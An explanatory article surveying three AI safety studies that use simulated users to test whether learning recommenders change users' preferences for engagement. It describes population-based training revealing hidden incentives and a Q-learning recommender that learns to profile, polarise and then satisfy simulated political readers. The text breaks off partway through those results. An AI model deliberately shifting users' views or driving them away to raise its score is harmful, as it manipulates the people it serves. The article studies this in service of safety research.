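# Simulated users built to test whether recommender systems learn to change preferences

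## Recommenders, changing users and the incentive to change them

A recommender system is a program that picks the few items a particular person will see from a stock far too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders order the posts in a Facebook feed, fill the sidebar on YouTube and suggest films on Netflix. What people read and watch can alter their tastes and opinions, so a recommender's choices may shape the preferences it is meant to serve. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers in AI safety (the study of how AI systems come to do things their designers did not intend) asked whether a recommender that learns from experience would learn to change its users, because changed users earn it a higher score. Each group experimented on simulated users it had written itself, rather than on people. These are small programs with internal preferences, a rule for choosing among items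 and a rule for how the preferences change.

### What a recommender optimises

A learning algorithm needs a number to maximize. The companies behind the big platforms care about advertising revenue and whether people come back. But *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that nobody has a good way to measure what a single post contributes to those goals, so they give little guidance to a program choosing the next post for one user. Platforms therefore use engagement, meaning any score built only from the user's moment-to-moment actions. According to the essay, which draws on sources up to about 2022, Facebook used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube used expected watch time, having dropped click-through rate in 2012 after clickbait thumbnails became widespread. To a first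 approximation, the program predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate post and sorts the posts by that prediction.

The simplest way to train such a predictor is supervised learning. The program receives past examples, each pairing a user and an item with the outcome (click or no click), and an optimiser adjusts the program's parameters until its predictions fit those outcomes. The usual theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which implies that the program's predictions don't affect later examples. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that recommendation can break this assumption, because the items shown can change what users like or make them leave the service.

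Reinforcement learning makes no such assumption. A learner takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, to collect more reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) model recommendation as a Markov decision process, the field's standard form. Its five parts include the state, which is mainly a record of how recent recommendations fared, such as the clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day; the actions, each of which is an item or bundle of items to show; the reward, a number computed from clicks or likes; and the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The user is modelled within the transition function, as part of the process that turns recommendations into clicks.

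The fifth part is the discount factor, written γ, which fixes how much future rewards count against immediate ones. In the usual formulation the learner maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present recommendation, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. At γ = 0.9 a click ten steps ahead counts for about a third of a click now. At γ = 0 every term but the first vanishes, and the learner is myopic: it optimises the immediate reward and nothing else. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, according to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but they describe a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning, with notable work from YouTube and Meta.

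### Why a changed user can be worth more

Suppose a user clicks on cookery videos half the time, and this taste never changes. The user clicks on car videos only 30 per cent of the time, but seeing one would permanently raise that figure to 60 per cent. A myopic learner compares only the immediate click rates, 0.5 and 0.3, and always shows cookery. With a discount factor of γ, always showing cookery is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), while always showing cars is worth 0.3 + 0.6γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 these values are 5.0 and 5.7, and cars are worth more for any γ above two thirds. The reward contains no term for the user's taste, but a learner that adds up future clicks will still count the extra clicks that come from changing it.

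The worry, in its simplest form, is that if some preferences are easier to predict or satisfy than others, a system can score better by moving users towards them. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences might lead to higher scores. The service may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong liking for one kind of content may bring more engagement than a mild interest in several. Whether the invented user has lost anything by acquiring a taste for cars is a separate, harder question.

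Krueger and colleagues observe that a recommender scored on the accuracy of its click predictions can improve its score either by predicting better or because its users become easier to predict. The same people may come to want different things, or the people who are hard to predict may leave. Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for any change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm's own outputs cause. They do not treat all ADS as bad. For example, a device that warns drivers of collisions is meant to change its own data by getting drivers to brake. In news recommendation, though, they regard improving the score through changes in the users as a form of cheating, which the score cannot detect because it measures only how accurate the predictions are, not how that accuracy was achieved.

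Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) had made an early version of the argument three years earlier in *Unknowable Manipulators*. They described the "curator algorithm" of a social network as a reinforcement learner whose state includes a rough estimate of the user's mental state. They argued that such a system, with masses of personal data and constant feedback on how people respond, could arrive at ways of manipulating users that the network's operator never intended and might not be able to recognise. They supported this largely by analogy. A program trained on an Atari boxing game had learned to win by trapping its opponent in a corner. During the 2016 American election, some companies had discovered by trial and error that targeted fake news brought in the most clicks, and had produced as much of it as they could. In the second case people did the optimising, so it shows that a profitable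 and harmful strategy existed but leaves open whether an algorithm would have found it.

The most widely spread version of this argument is probably in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote the study by Carroll and colleagues. Russell writes that for an algorithm built to maximise click-through, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

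That claim is about systems already in use, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, questions it. The post quotes the passage and grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but its author doubts that present ones do. The author argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any accuracy an algorithm gained by it would be too small to distinguish from noise, next to the much larger gain from showing people what they already want. The post also distinguishes a change in preferences from new knowledge of what is available, since the two look alike in click data. Someone who discovers and follows a new YouTube channel may want the same things as before. A commenter cited a Facebook paper on using deep reinforcement learning to adjust notifications as a sign that at least one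 platform was planning some way ahead, but conceded that the paper did not show whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

The argument also has a gap. A system trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded for what the user clicks next month, so training would not push it to change the user, even though doing so might well raise its accuracy in the long run.

### Incentives that exist and incentives that a learner acts on

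Krueger and colleagues define terms for this gap. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

Albanie and colleagues illustrate covert manipulation with a bar owner who gives away heavily salted snacks so that thirsty customers order more drinks. Because salt raises sales, the incentive to salt the snacks is present whether or not the owner has noticed. Suppose he tries out various snacks and judges each by the drinks that customers order within a minute of getting the bowl. Thirst takes longer than that to develop, so the results will never favour salt, however many trials he runs, and the incentive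 stays hidden from him. If he instead judges each snack by the whole evening's takings, then with enough trials the results will favour salt, and the incentive is revealed. He may still not pursue it, perhaps because he ran too few trials to distinguish the effect from normal variation in sales, or because free pizza sells even more beer.

A myopic recommender is like the owner with the one-minute rule. Krueger and colleagues note that if some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away, but a learner that gets no feedback on how its choices affect the later mix of users will not learn to do so. Machine learning routinely relies on keeping incentives hidden from the learner. For example, a model could score better by fitting itself to the test questions, so engineers keep the test set out of the training data.

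One weakness of hiding an incentive as a safeguard is that it depends on details of the training procedure that may look harmless to change. Krueger and colleagues examined population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Even if each learner is perfectly myopic, pursuing only immediate reward, and the reward is the same as before, this selection favours whichever learners happen to end up with users who yield more reward.

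The other weakness is that a learner can change its users without an incentive to. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier simulation work in which myopic recommenders also influenced users in systematically undesirable ways, as a by-product of giving them what they currently like. An experimenter who sees users' preferences drift therefore cannot conclude that the recommender has learned to change them. The absence of drift does not rule out an incentive either, because the incentive may be revealed but the learner too weak, or too briefly trained, to act on it.

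Kasirzadeh and Evans define the suspected behaviour, which they call user tampering, as a recommender changing a user's preferences to get more engagement later. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can influence preferences and would gain reward by doing so. The recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one state, it recommends something other than what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition is broad enough to include a recommender that holds back an article because reading it would put the user off the subject. But it uses the right comparison, between two worlds that differ only in whether recommendations affect later preferences.

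### Why the experiments use simulated users

Nobody can set up the second of those worlds with real people, and the first is nearly as hard. The logs that every platform keeps are not enough, because they record only what users did with the items that an old recommender showed them. A new recommender would show other items in another order, and the logs don't show how users would react to those items or how they would have changed after seeing fifty of them. Carroll and colleagues rule out static datasets for this reason.

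Their second reason, which also applies to live data, is that a platform observes clicks but not the preferences behind them. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, Alice and Bob, two students new to a platform, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, yet an article on federal politics will interest only Alice. A researcher who cannot tell Alice's preferences from Bob's at the start can hardly tell whether a recommender has since changed one set into the other.

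Researchers could train a long-horizon learner on real users and interview them as it learned. Carroll and colleagues cite several existing experiments on real users of recommenders. But for this one to succeed, the learner would have to discover how to manipulate people by trial and error on real users. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that experiments with actual users would obviously raise ethical questions, and Carroll and colleagues mention the cost and the risk of harmful side effects from gathering data with unsafe policies.

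A simulated user removes all these obstacles. It responds to whatever a new recommender shows it, and its preferences are variables in a program, which the experimenter can print at any step. The experimenter can also restart the same user with a different recommender. An influence rule determines how a recommendation changes the user's later preferences or use of the service, and the experimenter can delete this rule and train the learner again.

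The drawback is that somebody has to write the influence rule. Krueger and colleagues stress that shifts occur in their environment (the simulated users and content, together with the rules by which they respond) "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate. The incentive is therefore present in these programs because the researchers put it there. The experiments can test whether a given learner discovers the incentive and acts on it. Whether the incentive is also present on a real platform depends on how real people change, and simulated users provide no evidence about that.

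Three studies took this route:

- Krueger and colleagues released their preprint on 19 September 2020, following a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, and simulated a news service whose types of reader change their interests and their loyalty according to the article in the top position.
- Kasirzadeh and Evans first circulated their study in 2021 and published it in August 2023, at a conference on AI, ethics and society, and their simulated readers of political news become more partisan when the recommender shows them articles from the opposing side.
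- Carroll and colleagues presented an early version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), in September 2021, then released a preprint of the full study in April 2022 and published it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, with users who drift towards whatever preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy.

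## Reader types whose interests and loyalty drift

The earliest of the three simulations grew out of Krueger and colleagues' 2019 workshop paper, which dealt with learners that make their own task easier. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, illustrated the problem with a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make the prediction easier by waking its owner early. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which ways of training the robot might lead it to do this, even though nobody would program it to.

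In the 2020 study, Krueger and colleagues tested learning algorithms on two tiny tasks, which they call unit tests, before turning to a simulated news service. The unit tests are so simple that the researchers could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Two tests of short-sightedness

In the prediction task, the learner receives no input and must predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, at every step. One always has a variance of 1. The variance of the other depends on a hidden state. It is σ² in the ordinary state and zero in the favourable state, where the number is therefore always zero. The score is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both numbers. But the learner's predictions control the hidden state. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the number with the fixed variance, the next step will be in the favourable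 state.

Predicting just over 0.5 immediately raises the expected squared error on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but on the next step it removes an expected squared error of σ² on the other number. This reduces total error in the long run whenever σ² is above 0.25. The learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5.

The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

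| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the learner half a point more immediately but loses it a full point on the next step. A learner that always defects gets −½ per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount factor above one half, the learner should cooperate, but Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so it should defect. The learner does not observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

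Cooperation counts as the failure here because it means accepting a worse score now to set up a better situation later. A recommender would be doing this if it showed a reader a dull article today to make them a keener reader next week. Making a learner myopic is supposed to prevent this, and the tests check whether it does.

### Competition between learners

The ordinary algorithms passed when used on their own. The prediction task used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the predictions in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. The dilemma used REINFORCE, which makes an action more probable when a high reward follows it.

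Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT). After every T steps, PBT ranked the learners by their score on the last step alone and replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. The copies kept what the originals had learned, but PBT randomly changed their settings, such as the learning rate. Populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners played the dilemma. With large populations and short intervals, PBT often produced learners that failed the tests, although each learner's own training was still myopic. Large populations are more likely to contain an outlier that does unusually well by cooperating, and short intervals give PBT more chances to copy it before its own training pushes it back towards defection.

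This may be partly because PBT evaluates learners over a longer horizon than the one they optimize for. A learner that has cooperated throughout an interval will be in a better position at the end of it. But PBT produced failures even with T = 1, when it evaluates each learner on a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also picks up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is probably collecting the extra point for that earlier move. PBT copies learners based only on how well they are doing, so it copies the cooperators.

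Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and all get 0, with T = 1 and no training apart from the copying. One learner switches to defection and gets ½, because its last move was cooperative, and PBT copies it over one of the others. On the next step the copy gets ½ for the same reason, while the original gets −½. They stop here and write that the cycle repeats. Under the same rules, however, both defectors next get −½ while the three cooperators still get 0, and within a few more steps PBT has overwritten both defectors with cooperators. These extra steps support their conclusion, that cooperation can persist, more clearly than their own account does.

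Another experiment replaced PBT with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Learners cooperated here too, but only when T was greater than 1. Optimising reward over more than one step can therefore reveal the incentive even without PBT.

### A myopic algorithm that sometimes fails by itself

Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning without an outer layer to isolate the correlation. Their version keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. It usually takes the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it chooses at random (ε = 0.1). The discount factor was again zero.

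If the previous move were equally often cooperation and defection, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous move mostly receives the rewards for repetition, which are −½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating. An occasional defection after a series of cooperative moves earns ½ and raises the average for defection. If the learner then starts defecting repeatedly, a series of −½ rewards lowers that average and it returns to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both averages hovered around −0.07, and in the examples that Krueger and colleagues plotted, the learner cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In the other runs it settled on defection, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

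The learner failed in 10 of 30 runs, but to get this result Krueger and colleagues had to set the previous move to "cooperate" at the start of every run, instead of the usual half. They also gave the learner one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and receiving −½. Without an initialisation of this kind, it always learned to defect. The result shows that cooperation, once started, can sustain itself in an algorithm that puts no weight on the future, but it doesn't estimate how often Q-learning would fail in ordinary use. The cooperation persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they had no proof that it would last indefinitely.

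### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. As long as N is larger than the PBT interval, no learner returns to a copy before PBT next ranks the population. In the salted-snack example, this is like making all the bar owners in a town change bars every minute. An owner who salts his snacks makes customers thirsty, but they buy their drinks from another owner, so he does no better than the rest when their takings are compared.

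In both unit tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level found without PBT. In the dilemma, it makes cooperation a disadvantage because a learner that cooperates gives up reward and a competitor gets the benefit. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into mostly cooperative play. Context swapping was least effective with a small population and a short interval. With 10 learners and T = 1, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

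The aim is a learner with no incentive either to change its data or to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this indifference when the data involve human preferences, because they wouldn't want a recommender to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

### One step in the news service

The simulated news service has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type x has a loyalty, gₓ, which determines how often readers of that type turn up, and ten interests, one for each article type. The interest of reader type x in article type y is W(x, y). Both reader types and clicks come from the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the total. At every time step the following happens:

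1. The program draws a reader type, using the softmax of the ten loyalties.
2. The recommender sees the reader type, estimates the probability that the reader will click on each type of article, and draws the article for the top position, ŷ, from those probabilities.
3. The reader clicks on an article, which the program draws using the softmax of that reader type's interests.
4. The reader type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article: gₓ ← gₓ + α₁W(x, ŷ).
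5. Its interest in that type of article increases by a fixed amount: W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + α₂. The program then divides all ten of its interests by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1.

Krueger and colleagues base the loyalty rule on self-selection, in which people drift away from a service that doesn't interest them. The rule for interests represents the illusory truth effect, in which claims seem truer to people who have encountered them before. They use "covariate shift" for a change in who uses the service and "concept shift" for a change in what a given type of user clicks on. They describe the environment as "an extremely crude representation of reality".

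The click depends only on the reader's interests, so the article in the top position doesn't affect the click in the same step. Choosing the top article is therefore both a guess about the current click and a way of changing the reader's later interests, which shift even if the reader clicks on something else. Because step 5 rescales the interests, when a reader type becomes keener on one kind of article, any liking it has for the others declines slightly.

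In the main experiments, the loyalty rate α₁ was 0.03 and the interest rate α₂ was 0.003. Initial loyalties were random numbers close to zero, so the ten types were about equally common at the start.

A single recommendation changes a reader type's loyalty and interests only slightly. If a type is equally interested in all ten kinds of article, each interest is about 0.316, since the squares must add up to 1. If all ten types are also equally loyal, each accounts for 10 per cent of visits. When a reader of this type arrives and the recommender puts an article on top, the type's loyalty rises by 0.03 × 0.316, or about 0.0095, and its share of visits rises from 10 per cent to about 10.1 per cent. Its interest in that kind of article rises from 0.316 to about 0.319, whether measured before or after the rescaling. The chance that its next visitor clicks on such an article rises from 10 per cent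 to 10.03 per cent. The recommender would have to show this type the same kind of article about 380 times to raise the interest to 0.9.

These changes can make the recommender's task easier, because a reader with one dominant interest is more predictable than a reader with ten equal ones, and the predictable types may come to account for more of the visits. But the recommender is a small neural network (one hidden layer of 100 units) trained by supervised learning to predict the current click, so its training should not reveal any incentive to change readers.

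PBT could reveal that incentive. In each of 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues trained 20 such networks, each in its own copy of the service, and all copies started with the same readers. Every ten steps, PBT overwrote the four least accurate networks with copies of the four most accurate. It copied only the networks, not the settings, so each copy of the service kept its own readers. The control arm had the same 20 networks and random seeds but no copying.

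### More drift with PBT, for reasons that remain open

The update rules apply at every visit, so readers drift in both arms of this experiment. Krueger and colleagues therefore count as evidence only how PBT changes the speed and extent of the drift.

Krueger and colleagues measured how much a reader type's interests had changed by the cosine distance between its first and current interests, which is zero as long as the interests keep the same proportions. They measured change in the mix of readers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With PBT, accuracy rose faster and reached a higher level. The mix of readers and their interests both changed faster, and interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single reader type typically dominated the service. They ran the trials long enough for this to happen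 to show that the extra shift under PBT was not just temporary.

PBT also made the recommenders better at predicting, which might explain the extra shift, so Krueger and colleagues plotted the amount of shift against accuracy. Networks trained with PBT caused less shift than the others below 60 per cent accuracy and more above it, both in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive that PBT reveals.

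This comparison doesn't fully separate incentive from skill, because it doesn't account for time. Readers change at every step, so a network that learns slowly will have changed them more by the time it reaches, say, 40 per cent accuracy. That alone could explain why the networks without PBT caused more shift at low accuracy. The networks with PBT became accurate sooner and may have spent more of each trial at high accuracy while the drift built up, which could account for some of the extra shift above 60 per cent. Ranking the networks on a fixed panel of readers who never change would have been a useful further control. PBT would still have favoured good predictors, but no network could have gained by making its own readers easier to predict.

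The result for context swapping raises the same doubt. With 20 copies of the service and an interval of ten steps, the rotation met the condition that had worked in the unit tests, since no network returned to the same readers before the next ranking. Yet when Krueger and colleagues combined context swapping with PBT, it made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the shift. It mainly hampered learning in the networks without PBT. Their explanation is that the technique doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the service diverge. The best predictions for one copy's readers may be wrong for another's, so a network that keeps moving can't specialise.

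That may well be right, but it is also possible that most of the extra shift never came from networks profiting from the changes they had caused. In the unit tests, the unwanted behaviour largely disappeared when learners could no longer collect the benefit, which is good evidence that the benefit sustained it. In the news service, the shift continued after the same intervention. That is what one would expect if PBT increases shift mainly by producing better predictors, which put more appealing articles on top and so build loyalty faster. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The unit tests show that PBT can reveal an incentive to a myopic learner, and the news service shows that PBT can accompany more change in readers, but the evidence that the incentive *causes* the extra change is much weaker.

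### When the result holds

Krueger and colleagues also varied the two rates. Their results stayed qualitatively the same as long as the reader types were about equally common at the start and the loyalty rate was higher than the interest rate. They don't explain why the types had to start out about equally common, but when one type already dominates a service, the audience has little room to change further.

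They conjecture an explanation for the other condition. When the mix of readers changes, a network's earlier predictions for each type remain correct, and only their relative importance changes. When interests change, the predictions go out of date. If that happens too fast, PBT may be copying networks whose skill is already obsolete, so selection would help little. They add that the two rates act through different mechanisms and are not directly comparable, so the condition that α₁ exceed α₂ has no obvious counterpart on a real platform.

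This limits what the news service can show about changed preferences. Krueger and colleagues found the result where people's tastes change slowly compared with the make-up of the audience. A platform where users rarely leave but their tastes change quickly would fall outside that range.

### Equations that do not fit the results

Krueger and colleagues' published rules cannot produce the accuracies reported in the paper. If a reader likes one kind of article and is indifferent to the other nine, the rescaling sets the one interest to 1 and the others to 0. The softmax then gives the favourite a probability of e/(e + 9), or 23.2 per cent. If the reader mildly dislikes the other nine, this rises to 24.2 per cent, the maximum the rules allow. Even a recommender that knew every reader's interests perfectly would therefore guess right less than a quarter of the time on average, but the finding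 about strong learners depends on accuracies above 60 per cent.

Some unstated detail of the program could explain the difference. The program may have multiplied the interests by about 2.5 or more before applying the softmax, or readers may have clicked on their favourite kind of article instead of choosing at random according to their interests. Either would make 60 per cent possible, but both are guesses.

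One type also takes over faster than the printed rates seem to allow. Even if it had the maximum interest of 1 in every top article and the other nine types gained no loyalty, it would need about 470 steps on average to go from 10 to 95 per cent of visits. With interests near 0.316, and the other types gaining loyalty too, it would need thousands. Larger interests would speed this up, so a missing scale factor could explain both puzzles. If many readers, rather than one, visited in each "time step", that could explain the speed but not the other puzzle.

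Krueger and colleagues write that loyalty can increase or decrease, but under their equation it can fall only if a reader's interest in the top article is negative. An interest that starts out positive can never become negative, because step 5 only adds to it and then divides by a positive number. Whether loyalty can fall therefore depends on the initial interests, and the paper gives a distribution for the initial loyalties but not for the interests. The consequences are limited, because a type's share of visits can shrink without any loss of loyalty if other types gain more.

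None of the related documents settles these questions. Krueger and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, and it contains no link to code. They mention a simple test environment and a mitigation strategy in the abstract of their 2019 workshop paper, but no news service. Krueger did not include the study as a chapter in his doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021). Anyone rebuilding the news service, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they reused it, has to decide how large the interests are and whether they can be negative. The unit tests don't have this problem, because their rules are complete enough for a reader to work out the rewards by hand.

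## Readers who can be polarised

Krueger and colleagues trained recommenders to predict the current click, then looked for training procedures that would reveal an incentive to change later clicks. The learner in the second simulation adds up future clicks from the start, so it has this incentive without any special training procedure. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that Krueger and colleagues' learners don't closely reflect the reinforcement learners in recent recommender research, and they present their own study partly as a correction. The objection is accurate but somewhat beside the point, because Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether learners without foresight could end up acting on the incentive.

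Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal diagram to argue that almost any recommender built with reinforcement learning could learn to change its users. They then use five simulated readers of political news to test whether one such recommender does.

### From a recommendation to a later click

Their argument uses causal influence diagrams, a technique that Tom Everitt and colleagues developed for working out what a learner has reason to control. In these diagrams, squares represent the learner's decisions, circles things that vary by chance, and diamonds rewards. A solid arrow means one thing affects the probabilities of another. A dashed arrow into a square marks information the learner has when it makes that decision.

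The simplest diagram of a recommender contains only the platform's records, the recommendations and the rewards. The current record and the recommendation affect the next record, and comparing the two records gives the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans think the diagram also needs a circle at each step for the user's actual interests and opinions, which the platform never sees. Without it, the diagram can't show why Alice and Bob, the two students with identical click histories, have different chances of clicking on an article about federal politics. One arrow runs from the user's opinions to the next record, because opinions affect clicks. Another runs from each recommendation to the user's later opinions, because what people read affects what they think.

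These two arrows create a path from a recommendation, through the user's opinions, to later clicks and so to later reward. Everitt and colleagues say that a learner has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its expected reward. In user tampering, the event is a change in the user's opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans see no practical way to remove the path from articles to users' opinions to clicks. Keeping more detailed records would not stop a user's unrecorded opinions from affecting what they click on, and a platform can hardly prevent articles from affecting opinions. They conclude that practically all the leading designs based on reinforcement learning can learn to tamper with users' opinions.

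The diagram doesn't fully support this conclusion. An arrow shows that one thing may affect another, but not whether the effect is positive or negative, or how large it is. A recommender can learn to tamper only if changing the user would increase its reward, and it may have to give up clicks now to get more later. If the change in opinion is too small to make up for the lost clicks, the recommender has no incentive to tamper, even though the diagram includes a path for it.

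AI safety researchers had already studied reward tampering, in which a learner interferes with the process that calculates its reward. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its dirt sensor. Kasirzadeh and Evans put user tampering in a different class because the recommender does not change the reward function. A click is worth the same after a reader becomes more partisan, but the chance of a click, which is part of the transition function, changes. The polarised reader does click more, and those clicks are counted correctly in the reward.

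This matters because remedies for one kind of tampering may not work for the other. One remedy for reward tampering is to make the learner evaluate future outcomes with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by altering the function. A recommender built this way would still have an incentive to polarise its readers, since its present reward function already rewards the extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans review the remedies proposed for reward tampering and conclude that they do not transfer well to recommendation.

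They think the danger arises when success is defined as engagement and the recommender can anticipate how one recommendation affects the success of the next. They therefore suggest building a recommender from several models and using reinforcement learning only in those that represent other parties, such as content creators or society at large. The model representing the user would not look ahead. They offer this as a direction for research and did not test it.

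### Five readers and one influence rule

In the simulation, a session consists of 30 recommendations. Each time, the recommender chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article, and the reader either clicks on it or doesn't. The five readers start with these probabilities of clicking:

| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
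| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The program picks a reader at random for each training session, without identifying the reader to the recommender. The recommender's input is six running totals, which count how many articles of each kind it has shown and how many of each the reader has clicked on. It receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97 per cent as much as a click on the first. In effect, the recommender is trained to maximise the total number of clicks in the session.

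The influence rule applies when a left-wing reader is shown a right-wing article, or the reverse. Whether or not the reader clicks, the rule multiplies their probability of clicking on articles from their own side by a random number that averages more than 1, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call the polarisation factor. The reader's probability of clicking on the other two kinds of article stays the same, and the centrist reader's probabilities never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research in which seeing opposing views on social media made some people more partisan. They call the rule a significant simplification, meant to give the learner a causal effect it could use.

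Under this rule, showing readers what they already like does not change them. A recommender could show the strong left reader only left-wing articles for the whole session, and the reader's probabilities would be the same at the end. It can polarise a reader only by showing articles that the reader will probably ignore. This makes tampering easier to detect than in Krueger and colleagues' news service, where a recommender could change its readers just by serving their current interests.

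The published version does not give the size of the polarisation factor, but in an earlier version Kasirzadeh and Evans drew it uniformly from between 1.01 and 1.10. The maximum click probability is also uncertain, because the main text sets it at 0.75 and the formal definition in the appendix sets it at 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the 0.75 limit as arbitrary and say they imposed it because a reader who clicked on every article from their own side seemed unrealistic.

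### When polarising a reader pays

Suppose the recommender is given the reader's type (strong left), the polarisation factor (always 1.1) and the maximum click probability (0.75). Showing this reader 30 left-wing articles would produce 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average.

The recommender can do better by starting with seven right-wing articles. These would get only 0.7 clicks in total, but they would raise the reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles to 0.4 × 1.1⁷, or 0.78, which the limit reduces to 0.75. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get 17.25 clicks. The total is 17.95, almost 50% more than a recommender would get if it left the reader's opinions unchanged.

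The advantage depends heavily on the factor. Replacing the first left-wing article with a right-wing one costs 0.3 clicks, the difference between 0.4 and 0.1. If the factor is p, each of the 29 left-wing articles that follow gains 0.4 × (p − 1) clicks. The recommender breaks even when

29 × 0.4 × (p − 1) = 0.3

which gives p ≈ 1.026. Below that value, no number of right-wing articles would repay its cost, and the best plan is to show only left-wing ones. Slightly above it, polarising the reader pays, but hardly at all:

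| Polarisation factor | Best number of right-wing articles to show first | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.00 |
| 1.03 | 4 | 12.11 |
| 1.055 | 11 | 14.80 |
| 1.10 | 7 | 17.95 |

The recommender needs fewer right-wing articles with a factor of 1.10 than with 1.055 because the reader reaches the limit sooner. At 1.055, the average in the earlier version, the best plan earns nearly three extra clicks. The disagreement over the limit matters little at 1.055, where a maximum of 1 would raise the total only from 14.8 to 14.9, but it would matter more at 1.10, where the same maximum would raise the total to 21.

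The influence rule also makes every change last for the rest of the session, so the value of polarising a reader depends on how many articles remain. With a factor of 1.055, the first right-wing article makes up for its initial loss only if at least 14 others follow it, so a recommender that is going to polarise this reader should do it early. The factor needed to make up for that loss would be about 1.083 in a session of 10 articles and about 1.008 in a session of 100. Kasirzadeh and Evans recommend longer sessions for future work. Under their rule, these would make much weaker influence worth exploiting, provided the change in the reader didn't wear off.

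All this assumes that the recommender can identify the reader from the start. In the simulation, it has to do so from the reader's clicks, which uses up some of the session.

### Profile, polarise, satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each recommendation in each state. After training, they ran it for 10,000 sessions with each reader and plotted how often it chose each kind of article at each step.

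For the two left-wing readers, the strategy had three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, the recommender showed left-wing and centrist articles, and the reader's responses gave it evidence about their preferences.
2. In roughly the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these readers rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the readers were now more likely to click on.

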